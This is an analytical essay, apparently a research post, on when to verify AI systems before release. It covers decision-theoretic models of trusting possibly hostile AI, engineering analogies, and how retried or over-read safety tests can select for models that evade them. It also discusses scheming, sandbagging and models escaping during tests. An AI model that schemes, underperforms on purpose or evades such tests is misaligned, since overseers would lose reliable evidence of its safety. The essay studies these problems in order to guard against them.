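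The head of safety's case is different, because the 80 that she expects from a perfect check comes from releasing a safe system. A careless rival doesn't reduce this gain, but it can change what she would do without a check. Holding back now carries an expected loss, so the break-even probability drops to 1,000(1 − q)/(100 + 1,000(1 − q)). If q is 0.6, the new threshold is 0.80. Above that value of q, she too would deploy without a check, despite a one-in-five chance of disaster, because most of the disaster would probably happen anyway. A perfect check is then worth 200(1 − q) to her.

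In this model, rivals therefore make it less useful to discover that a system is dangerous, and they make it rational for a cautious developer to take risks it would otherwise refuse. Both effects depend on q, which is a guess about other people's behaviour. If two laboratories each assume the other will deploy, both can deploy even though each would have preferred that neither did.

The result changes again if the company can repair half of the unsafe systems it catches and release them in time to keep the rival from deploying. A perfect check is then worth 27.5 to the head of product, even if the rival would otherwise be certain to deploy. This is the 5% chance that the system is unsafe, times the 50% chance of a repair, times the difference of 1,100 in value between a safe release and a disaster.

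### Deciding without a check

Sometimes no useful check exists, or the developer has to act before one can be done. The developer then has to decide how much to rely on a system that may not share its aims. Two recent papers analyse this choice mathematically, and both consider relying on such a system for some things and not others.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should let an AI agent decide for her. They point out that people constantly hand decisions to others whose interests differ a little from their own, such as financial advisers who charge fees. In their model, the answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning which actions and problems are open to it. The person may be uncertain about all three. Herrmann and colleagues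 assume that both she and the agent maximise expected value and update by Bayes' rule, which they admit is rarely true of real AI systems.

Their main theorem concerns universal delegation, which means being willing to hand over any decision whatever. This is rational only under a very strict condition. If the person learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted, and then preferred one action to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. An agent that is right about the facts and slightly wrong about what matters fails the condition, because some possible decision will turn on the difference. (The theorem assumes a rich enough range of possible decisions, and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values.)

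Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain is about to be offered a bet on it, on terms she doesn't yet know. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is far too timid, and that it is certain to rain if the agent's figure is 60% and to stay dry if it is 40%. She should let the agent decide about the bet, whatever the terms. It will turn down some bets that she would want to take if she knew its figure, but on average it will never do worse than she would alone.

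When the decisions aren't known in advance, Herrmann and colleagues compare the results the person can expect from her own choices with those she can expect from the agent's, weighting each kind of problem by how likely it is to come up. An agent's abilities can then matter more than its alignment, for better or worse. An agent that tries to give her the worst outcome it can is still worth having if its worst option is better than her best. An agent with excellent values may be a bad choice if its abilities lead it into much more dangerous situations.

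They also suggest that a person could learn whether to delegate by trying it repeatedly and tracking the results. In their preliminary simulations, this converged on the best policy. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and it would be no help for a system whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a starker case, closer to the worked example. A hospital must decide which patients should get a risky heart treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each group of patients needs the treatment. An AI could use further information about individual patients to identify those who need it, but the hospital can't find out whether the AI is completely aligned with it or trying to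 do as much harm as possible.

The hospital can check the AI's report against its own records, but this gives it limited protection. Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and they are exactly the patients who share some attribute. A hostile AI can report that none of these patients need it and that two thirds of the other 60% do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate in the records. The hospital then treats the 60%, none of whom need it.

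The hospital can limit how many patients the AI can influence, by choosing which information to reveal to it. If only 25% of patients need the treatment, and the AI sees just one attribute, which 1% of patients have, it can cause the mistreatment of at most 1% of patients. It can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 99%, because the hospital knows that most of them don't need it.

In the benchmark case of Fudenberg and Liang, if fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the patients in every group need the treatment, the hospital should use the AI fully when it is more likely aligned than hostile, and not at all when it is more likely hostile. Each additional patient under the AI's influence adds as much to the possible harm as to the possible benefit, so if the first such patient is worth the risk, every other patient is too. The hospital therefore gains nothing by increasing the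 AI's influence gradually as its trust grows.

Partial reliance becomes optimal when that balance changes. If 40% of the patients in a group need the treatment, a hostile AI with full information can tell the more damaging lie described above. The hospital should then use the AI fully if the chance that it is hostile is below one third, restrict it to a fifth of the patients if the chance is between one third and one half, and not use it at all if the chance is higher.

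Fudenberg and Liang also consider a hospital that can limit how informative the attributes are. If at most a third of patients need the treatment, the hospital may do best to choose attributes that can prove that a patient needs it but can never prove that a patient doesn't. A hostile AI can then do less harm than an aligned one can do good. With 30% of patients in need, the hospital does best to rely partly on the AI when the chance that it is hostile is between 35% and about 71%, so the hospital would still make some use of an AI that was probably hostile.

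Their analysis covers a single decision and an AI that is either wholly friendly or wholly hostile, and they leave partial alignment to future work. Even so, it shows that a nervous developer in the worked example can't turn a bad bet into a good one just by deploying on a smaller scale. If a release to a tenth of the customers brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the expected harm, then at 0.80 its expected value is −12 instead of −120, which is still a loss. A limited release is worth considering only if it reduces the harm by a larger factor than the benefit.

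Suppose the company can also deploy the system under tight restrictions, with no access to outside networks and human approval for important actions. The restricted release gains 40 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it isn't. The head of safety puts the probability that it is safe at 0.80, so for her the restricted release has an expected value of 32 − 20 = 12, and she would choose it over holding back. A perfect check is then worth 68 to her instead of 80, because she can get 12 without it. The head of product would still deploy without restrictions, so a perfect check would still be worth 50 to him.

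The weak test, which half of unsafe systems pass, was worth nothing to the head of safety when she could only deploy fully or hold back. With a restricted release as a third option, she would choose it after a pass and hold back after a failure, which makes the test worth 6.8 to her. Restrictions can replace some checking, but they can also make a weak test useful by creating decisions it is good enough to guide.

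These figures are for a case where the loss from an unsafe system is only ten times the gain from a safe one. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability for a full release would be 0.9999. The head of product, at 0.95, would hold back if his only options were a full release or none. A perfect check would be worth 95 to him, all of it from the case where the system is safe. The better of the two imperfect tests would be worth nothing, because it passes too many unsafe systems. He would deploy after a pass only if fewer than about 2 in every 1,000 unsafe systems passed. With losses that large, expected-value reasoning leads to nearly the same policy as a flat rule against deploying unverified systems.

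## The view that an unverified system should not be built

Some people think nobody should release, or even build, a powerful AI system in the hope that it will turn out to be safe, whatever the result of the calculation. A short exchange in the comments under Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) contains both this view and the obvious reply.

Grace questioned a traditional argument that alignment is hard because human values are too complex to write down fully and so fragile that a small mistake would make the future worthless. She thought a machine-learning model would capture these values better than a person trying to list them. For example, a person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a model trained on pictures of faces would probably get most faces right. She also doubted that small errors would be fatal unless an AI system took over the world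 suddenly. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on whether people could correct AI systems faster than those systems gained influence, which she called an empirical question.

In the comments, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah argued about whether a model would learn the same concepts as people. Wentworth asked how anyone could verify that it had. Shah replied that he was only predicting what would happen, not claiming that anyone could verify it. Wentworth thought this might be the crux of their disagreement. He wrote that verifying safety is "the whole point of AI safety research", and that hoping for a system that just happened to be safe was ordinary AI development. He didn't insist on proof and would have accepted reasoning from strong enough prior knowledge.

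Another reader objected that the goal is to save the world, and that if the world is saved, it doesn't matter whether anyone verified beforehand that it would be. On this view, verification is a means to that end, and there may be others.

Wentworth answered with an analogy in which an engineer is responsible for the safety of a bridge that will be by far the largest in the world. An assistant has studied millions of existing bridges, including earlier record-breakers, and reports that a scaled-up standard design is unlikely to fall down. Wentworth would find this comforting, but he wouldn't go ahead until somebody had run simulations. He told the reader to ask any bridge designer whether verification would matter "so long as the bridge stood up".

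### What the bridge comparison shows

The engineer has to decide whether to verify the design before anyone knows the outcome. Wentworth and his critic can therefore both be right: verification matters only as a means, and an engineer who skips it makes a bad decision even if the bridge lasts for centuries.

Wentworth also raises model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the method that produced a probability is sound. Suppose the assistant's records show that practically all bridges of the standard design stand, but there is a 10% chance that some new effect at the new length brings down half of all bridges that long. The chance that this one will stand is then about 95%, and adding another million short bridges to the records wouldn't raise it. Someone would have to find out whether the effect exists to get a better estimate.

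Wentworth wrote that simulations of a bridge leave very little model uncertainty, but that is true only if the engineers have included the right physics. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge calculated its loads but didn't account for how wind could make such a light, slender deck twist. The bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened. Engineers can trust their simulations more today partly because they studied failures like that one.

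AI developers can test a model, but they can't simulate it the way engineers simulate a bridge, because they have no equations that predict from its design what it will do in a new situation. They also have rivals who might build a worse system if they take more time, a risk that bridge engineers don't face.

### What engineers require

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, by two computer scientists who work on safety-critical systems (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), describes three ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can keep faults out of it, have it detect and correct errors before they cause a failure, or limit the damage from a failure and recover. For example, a train that stops when its equipment fails limits the damage.

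Engineers of critical computer-controlled systems rely mainly on preventing faults, and they typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish that rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion tests in a row without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test a second. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. Engineers therefore need to understand almost completely how the system works, what could go wrong and why their design prevents it.

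Bloomfield and Rushby consider that level of understanding infeasible for current AI, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and can't see in detail how it works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by contrast, proposes quantitative guarantees based on three components: a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. It argues that this approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative.

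Bloomfield and Rushby don't conclude that nobody should build AI. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and surrounding it with outside checks, preferably several different ones, so that no single failure causes an accident. In a self-driving car, for example, an AI system can recognise other vehicles while conventional software limits how the car responds to them. They regard aligning opaque models as intractable, and aim to use AI safely rather than to make the AI itself safe.

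This is good advice for a car, but it is less clear what follows for a system that might cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby write that existential threats, even improbable ones, would need "massive assurance", but in October 2025 they thought such threats were remote and a distraction from nearer harms. Someone who disagrees about that but accepts the rest of their analysis will hold a position close to Wentworth's. Keeping faults out is infeasible for now, and recovering afterwards is no use if the harm is irreversible. The only strategy left is to catch errors in time, which requires a definition of an error clear enough for a guard to detect one.

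Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and physicist, discusses how hard such a definition would be in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). His colleagues at a former engineering job built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, then compared the predictions with measurements from many tests. They checked whether the device passed, and also looked for discrepancies that might reveal something they had left out. They couldn't test the probe's sensor in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time.

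Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have written down what running a cloud computing business would require, because the business didn't exist yet. The AI would be valuable because it could work out such things for itself, so nobody could write the usual kind of specification for it. Yet Byrnes calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for getting something to work the first time in a very new situation. He thinks AI developers will face such a situation when their systems first have a chance to seize power irreversibly. He suggests that the specification might have to describe an AI's motivation rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how to write one.

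Several readers thought Byrnes was asking for too much. One proposed making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, just as engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes replied that a car may work 99.99% of the time on a warm indoor track and still fail in cold rain, so high reliability in test conditions doesn't show that it is robust. Another reader pointed out that a company would run many copies of a model. If 99.9% of them were aligned, engineers could treat the problem as building a reliable system from unreliable parts, with some copies checking others. This works badly, however, if whatever makes one copy fail makes the others fail too.

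A third suggestion was to specify only the outcomes the system must prevent and the conditions in which they could occur. This is a smaller task than specifying everything a successful company should do. Byrnes answered a similar objection by saying that nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably obey even a simple prohibition such as "don't break the law".

### Risk to people who have not agreed to it

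If a bridge falls, most of the people on it will have had no part in approving the design. Value-of-information calculations can include their losses, but these people may still have a complaint even if the overall result is acceptable. Suppose a company's gamble has a positive expected value because it would make a billion people slightly richer, while a small group bears most of the danger. Members of that group could reasonably ask why other people's gains entitle the company to endanger them.

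If someone points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger, pulls the trigger and hits an empty chamber, the stranger is no worse off. Most people would still say that the shooter wronged the stranger, even if the stranger never finds out. If so, a developer could wrong people by releasing a system it had no good reason to think safe, even if the system was safe all along, because avoiding a catastrophe by luck wouldn't justify the decision.

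A ban on all such risks would go much too far because, as Robert Nozick recognised in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), almost everything people do creates some risk for others. Drivers, for example, don't ask every pedestrian for permission before driving to work. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, but he accepts exposure if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but most people benefit from a system in which everyone may drive under the same rules.

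Verification alone wouldn't satisfy Hansson's condition. A company could establish beyond doubt that its system carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the people exposed to it might still get too little in return, or might reject the risk whatever they got. A little-tested product that is cheap, useful and unlikely to hurt anyone seriously could easily meet the condition. But verification does give people outside the company a figure they can examine when they decide whether to accept the risk, which they wouldn't have if the company were relying on a hunch.

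If training has already settled whether the system is safe, it is hard to say what risk the company imposes. A safe system arguably imposes none. But the revolver's chamber was also either loaded or empty before the shooter pulled the trigger, and the shooter was still at fault for acting without knowing which. A developer is open to the same criticism if it could have found out more and chose not to. The criticism is weaker if no useful test existed. Waiting for one has downsides too, and they may fall on people who never agreed to wait.

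### When luck has to hold more than once

A developer that gets one safe system by luck will usually want to build another. Suppose each new system has a 0.8 chance of being safe, independently of the others. The chance that five in a row are safe is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. For ten, it is about 0.11. So although an 80% chance of safety might seem tolerable for a single system, a developer should not accept it repeatedly.

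However, the systems' chances of being safe may not be independent. A single fact about the training method, such as whether it instils the intended aims, might make them all safe or all unsafe. If the method has a 0.8 chance of working, the chance that every system is safe is also 0.8, whether there are five systems or fifty.

The company described earlier gains 100 from a safe release and loses 1,000 from an unsafe one. If the safety of each of its five systems is independent of the others, it needs to check each one separately, but if a single shared fact determines whether all five are safe, it needs only one check, before the first release.

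In that second case, the company could learn by deploying the first system unchecked. It would expect to lose 120 on that release, but there is a 0.8 chance that the system would prove safe and the company could then deploy the other four for a gain of 400. The whole plan therefore has an expected value of 200, which a perfect check beforehand would raise to 400. This kind of trial and error depends on the company finding out promptly whether the first system was safe, and surviving if it wasn't. If the first failure could leave no one able to continue, the loss would be far greater than 1,000.

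A company that doesn't know which case it is in can learn something from its record. If it thinks the two cases equally likely, four safe systems in a row should raise its estimate of the probability that the fifth is safe from 0.80 to about 0.93. But four systems may have caused no catastrophe only because they were too weak to do serious harm, and then their record is little evidence about whether a more capable fifth system is safe.

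The shared fact may also hold only up to a point. A training method might work only for as long as human supervisors can judge what a model does. Every system before that point would be safe, and the record would look best just before the first failure. Byrnes makes a similar point with the old worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful wouldn't have shown that the full-sized bomb was safe. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* accordingly lists verification separately from "scaling", which is confidence that the same techniques would work on more capable models.

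To tell these cases apart, researchers have to study the method as well as the finished system. They could train several models the same way from different random starting states. If good tests found only some of them aligned, the method would neither always work nor always fail. If all the models were aligned, researchers could change the data or the rewards to see what the result depended on, and then check whether that condition would still hold for a more capable model. An audit that clears one model doesn't answer these questions, so the developer would have to pay for another audit for the next model.

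### How people read a lucky success

People tend to mistake luck for safety even when its role is visible. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had taken risky shortcuts under time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or had a problem that chance kept from ruining it. Participants judged the manager with the near miss much like the one whose mission went smoothly, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option than people who didn't.

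The physicist Richard Feynman had found the same habit at NASA. He served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and wrote an appendix to its report. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, but officials treated the shuttles' safe return as a reason to keep flying. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three.

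Feynman, too, used a bridge to explain the mistake. Suppose engineers design a bridge to carry three times the expected load, which gives it a margin against surprises. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, although it is still standing. Like the erosion of the rings, the crack was not part of the design, so something is happening that the engineers don't understand.

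He also reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. Before the Challenger accident, shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. That record had a probability of about 79% if the engineers were right, and was almost certain if the managers were. It therefore supported the managers' figure only slightly, by a ratio of less than 1.3 to 1, and the damaged rings were much more informative than the safe landings.

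Reliability engineers treat near misses as evidence of danger. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) lists investigating near misses among the field's standard methods, alongside failure analysis and risk calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend near-miss detection for systems too important to fail, so that people can act before a dangerous stage of development or deployment. Near misses are hard to notice in AI. If a misaligned model never gets a good opportunity to do harm, its users will see ordinary helpful behaviour, and the company will count the release as another success unless somebody looks for the misalignment.

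### Whether the demand is too strict

A rule that developers can't meet may do little good. In a discussion titled *High reliability orgs and AI companies*, one participant expected "normalization of deviance" if AI companies adopted expensive practices that didn't suit their work. The term means that people come to accept breaking a rule as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Checklists work in aviation, the participant argued, because people understand flying well enough to know what to put on them. AI researchers mostly don't understand AI that well, and could end up following the practices only as a formality.

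It is also unclear whether the rule bans building unverified systems or only deploying them. Developers can't run most tests on a system until they have built it, so a ban on building would leave them to rely on theory and on evidence from weaker models. A ban on deployment would allow testing. The difference matters less if a system could escape or cause harm inside the company during tests, because building it would already endanger other people.

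*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools to formally verify in a useful way. Researchers could simplify the arithmetic, but their proof would then apply to a different model. A proof of safety also relies on a description of the world, which is partly unknown, and the proof is only as good as that description. Proof would therefore move some of the uncertainty from the AI system to the description of its surroundings, which is where the designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge went wrong.

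Evidence short of proof can still be useful. Karnofsky described the obstacles to testing in Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure*, but thought that imperfect measures and some luck could be enough. In an online discussion, one researcher thought developers could probably make a safety case that kept the risk from a very powerful but poorly understood system to around 1–5%. They would combine monitoring, restrictions on what the system could do, and experiments on how misalignment arises. The researcher called this level of risk horrifying, but could imagine accepting it in an emergency such as an impending war. A developer who dismissed all evidence short of proof could not distinguish that system from one with a 50% risk.

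Whether a developer should work on verification can depend on whether it is able to refuse to deploy. Suppose a company has time for one of two projects. The first would improve its training and give its next system a 90% chance of being safe, but nobody could confirm whether the system was safe. The second would have a 50% chance of producing a provably safe system in time. If it failed, the company would have only a system trained in the old way, with a 70% chance of being safe.

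If the company will deploy a system regardless, it should choose the first project, because the second gives only an 85% chance of safety overall. Wentworth's critic had this situation in mind, where a safer outcome matters more than a verified one. But if the company can hold back, and the gains and losses are the same as before, the first project is worth nothing, because its 90% chance of safety is just below the break-even probability and the company wouldn't deploy. The second is worth 50, because half the time it produces a system the company can safely release, and otherwise the company can wait.

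## The view that checks can make matters worse

By Good's theorem, evidence doesn't leave a decision-maker worse off in expectation if they get it for free, read it correctly and then make the best choice. Companies don't always meet these conditions. Their staff may read more into a clean result than it supports, or repeat a test until the system passes. Testing also takes people and time that could be used elsewhere. The AI system can even cause harm during an evaluation, including to organisations that had no part in it, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*.

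### Reading too much into a pass

Suppose the head of safety in the earlier example thinks the system has a 0.80 probability of being safe and has only the weak test, which 90% of safe systems and half of unsafe ones pass. She should hold back even if the system passes. If she takes a pass to mean that the system is safe and deploys it, she can expect a gain of 72 from the safe case and a loss of 100 from the unsafe one, for a total of −28, compared with 0 for holding back.

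Over-reading a pass hurts people who would otherwise have been careful. Someone who would have deployed with no test, at an expected loss of 120, would be better off using the test even if they over-read a pass, because it would stop half of the unsafe systems.

Companies do seem to read too much into their tests. In 2025, AI Lab Watch complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain why those results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that the model fell short of its high-risk threshold, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion.

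Other researchers reran some of Meta's tests of its model's hacking ability, taking more trouble to draw out what the model could do, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta had reached the right conclusion from tests that couldn't support it, and its report made the model's safety look confirmed when it wasn't.

Even an honestly reported clean result is weaker evidence about rare harms, which may include the catastrophic ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how much a clean result should change someone's belief, assuming the test prompts are roughly independent trials. Suppose a model answers 520 prompts without one harmful output, and its developer was already 80% confident that a new training method had halved the rate of harm. If halving would mean a drop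 from 1% to 0.5%, the developer should now be about 98% confident. If it would mean a drop from 0.1% to 0.05%, the developer's confidence should rise only to about 84%, because a clean result was likely at either rate.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "evaluation deception" for the habit of treating results from a narrow test as evidence of broader safety, and warns that benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deployment. Safety scores also often rise with general capability, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), so a company can pass off ordinary scaling as progress on safety.

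### What people do after an all-clear

Medical researchers have studied how a reassuring result changes behaviour. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports on patients who had a negative result from bowel screening and later learned that they had bowel cancer. They described the result as "an all clear" and didn't question it, although the screening materials included advice to watch for symptoms. In the interviews reported in *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, people often said they had put off seeing a doctor about alarming symptoms because of an earlier all-clear, sometimes from years before. They also feared looking like hypochondriacs, and some had received no advice on what to do if symptoms came back.

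These studies show that false reassurance happens, but they can't show how often, because they rely on people's later explanations of their own delays. Other evidence suggests a milder effect. Members of the focus groups in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* thought a negative result might lead them to wait and monitor a symptom, but would not keep them from the doctor if it persisted. Researchers have also worried that smokers take a clear lung scan as permission to keep smoking. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* cites studies in which up to half of patients felt less motivated to quit after screening, but reports that most of the evidence from large randomised trials counts against that worry.

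A company might monitor its system less closely after the system passes a test, and this can hurt even a developer who would have deployed without a test. Suppose the head of product, who puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.95, can monitor it after release, and that monitoring halves the loss if it is unsafe. With monitoring and no test, deployment is worth 95 − 25 = 70 to him. Adding the weak test raises this to 73 if he keeps monitoring after a pass, but lowers it to 60.5 if the pass leads him to stop.

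People can also read too much into a failed test. Transformer reports that researchers and officials say tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, have produced headlines that their methods don't justify. In the example, a developer who was 99.5% sure of a system should deploy it even after it failed the better test, which only 20% of unsafe systems pass. That developer would lose about 6 on average by running the test and treating a failure as conclusive.

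### Thresholds, error rates and outsiders

A developer can guard against reading too much into a pass by deciding beforehand what result would justify deployment. With the stakes assumed here, the head of safety could write down that she will deploy after a pass only if fewer than 36% of unsafe systems would pass the same test. The weak test doesn't meet that condition, so she would know before running it that a pass wouldn't justify deployment.

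But she can apply her rule only if she knows the test's error rate, and a company that sets its own thresholds can reinterpret them. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic said when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered one of its biology tests valid for ruling out danger, because models were scoring too well on it. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below that test's threshold and didn't mention the earlier statement.

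Publishing error rates would help readers as well as developers. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different on an evaluation that catches 60% of real faults (its sensitivity) than on one that catches 99%. Someone must first measure sensitivity on systems whose faults are already known, and those faults may not resemble the ones that matter.

Independent testers have less reason to read a result generously. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, which claimed that its models were unable to scheme, wrote a counter-case arguing that the tests didn't justify that claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists their reasons. DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, the tests of whether it understood its own situation were narrow, and the stealth tests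 were less independent of one another than their number suggested. More testing of the same kind wouldn't have exposed these faults, because they lie in what DeepMind inferred from the scores.

Outside auditors can also have conflicts of interest, or too little access to find anything. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access, so a reader often can't tell how far to trust an auditor's opinion. An outsider's approval probably reassures people more than the company's own, so it does more harm if they read too much into it.

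### Testing until something passes

Suppose an unsafe system fails the better test. The staff make superficial changes and test it again, up to five times. If the attempts are independent, its probability of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The table shows what happens if the head of safety starts at 0.80 and deploys as soon as the system passes.

| Attempts allowed | Unsafe systems that pass at least once | Probability of safety after a pass | Expected value of deploying on a pass |
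|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.95 | 32 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.92 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.89 | −17.7 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.86 | −54.5 |

By the third attempt, a test that was well worth running has become worse than no test. The probabilities in the third column are for someone who knows only that the system passed within the permitted number of attempts. Someone who knew that a system had failed four times before passing would put the chance that it was safe at about 0.4%, because safe systems hardly ever fail four times in a row. The harm therefore comes from ignoring the failures, and a developer could prevent much of it by reporting every attempt. People could still disagree about whether the changes made between attempts were superficial. If the changes fixed the fault, the earlier failures are effectively those of a different system, and the company will usually believe that they did.

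Repeating a test doesn't by itself make it less reliable. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. She can ask a thousand people, and whoever gets it right probably speaks French. Bob puts the sentence and the offer on a poster, so people who speak no French look up the answer before they reach him. Discarding a failed model and starting again with an unrelated training idea is like Alice's method, while patching the model until it stops failing is closer to Bob's. Even with Alice's method, a long run of failures suggests that few of the ideas work, which should lower confidence in the model that finally passes.

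Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* plan falls in between, because staff rewind the training after a warning sign but use what they learned in the next attempt. Its author, Sam Bowman, concedes that each round selects slightly for models that pass the tests. If a model gets through only after many rounds, he writes, "we should worry that it's still dangerously misaligned" and that the process has selected for a model that can evade the tests. He finds it plausible that developers with excellent versions of all the methods he lists could repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage. With only two or three methods and bad luck, the process could fail after a handful of rounds.

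Arithmetic shows why the number of methods matters so much. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has about an 18% chance of passing both in the same round at least once in five rounds. With six such tests, the chance is only about 6% after a thousand rounds. But if one trick defeats all six, they are no better than one test, and the chance is back at 67% after five rounds. Bowman wants researchers to look for such tricks by building deliberately misaligned models and trying to get them past the tests. He admits that failing to do so would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

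He accepts the risk because he doesn't expect developers in a competitive, lightly regulated industry to wait until alignment is understood more deeply. He also thinks it would be very hard for a model of roughly human ability to evade half a dozen good methods at once. He reports that there have so far been essentially no cases of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly couldn't have caught. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't include a fault that no method can detect.

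The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of training. But once staff change the training in response to a reserved test's result, they have begun to select for models that pass it. Bowman suggests adding new tests late in the process, and sees more need for them with each round of changes. Someone then has to keep inventing tests that don't share the weaknesses of the old ones.

### Costs outside the decision

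Research on checking can also affect other projects and people. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had been teaching interpretability to newcomers to AI safety, included such effects in a long attack on the field in 2023, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that people who understand models better can also make them more capable, and will find that easier than making them safer, because capability has clear measures and safety doesn't. He thought findings about how models continue patterns in text had already led to better designs.

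He also thought too many people were working on interpretability. At ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about it. He wanted more people to work on governance, tests for dangerous capabilities and public warnings. He also feared that interpretability would create a false sense of control. He had once spent five hours studying the mechanics of a small model and come away feeling that he understood far more than he did.

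The researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew how it worked. He also argued that the safety by design Segerie wanted would require understanding what goes on inside the networks. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field. Rohin Shah described DeepMind's interpretability work as a bet on new abilities, such as telling whether a model's alarming behaviour came from deception or an ordinary mistake, that could improve other alignment techniques. He added that Segerie's complaints that others could misuse the tools and that training against the tools would teach models to evade them applied to any technique for building aligned models. He suspected that Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI development.

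That was at least close to the truth, because the post proposed waiting a couple of decades. Tools that make powerful systems easier to build look much worse to someone who thinks such a pause is achievable than to someone who expects the systems to arrive anyway.

Segerie later reviewed his post and decided he had probably been wrong about capabilities. Interpretability hadn't boosted them significantly, and he no longer thought useful results would be too dangerous to publish. He still gave a 70–90% probability to his claim about a false sense of control. As part of his evidence, he cited researcher Stephen Casper's report of a policy memo that dismissed AI safety advocates as silly because interpretability had been "solved".

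Even if the tools never help anyone build a stronger model, they still take staff and time. Stating a threshold beforehand can reduce this, because a developer who sees that no possible result would change the decision can drop the test and assign the people to other work. This works for tests of finished systems, but not for the kind of basic research Ngo defended, which might make possible a check that nobody can yet describe.

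## Whether tests can tell safe systems from unsafe ones

If 90% of safe systems pass a test, then at the stakes used so far, the head of safety can rely on a pass only when fewer than 36% of unsafe systems also pass. That limit is lenient, but it halves each time the loss from an unsafe release doubles.

She also has to show that her test meets the limit, and the obvious way is to run it on systems she knows are unsafe. If a share f of unsafe systems would pass, the chance that none of n such systems passes is (1 − f)ⁿ. If n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5% and none of the systems passes, she can be 95% confident that the true share is below f. For small f, this takes about 3/f systems, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

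| Loss from an unsafe release | Highest tolerable share of unsafe systems that pass | Unsafe systems to test, with none passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 82 |
| 100,000 | 0.36% | about 830 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.036% | about 8,300 |

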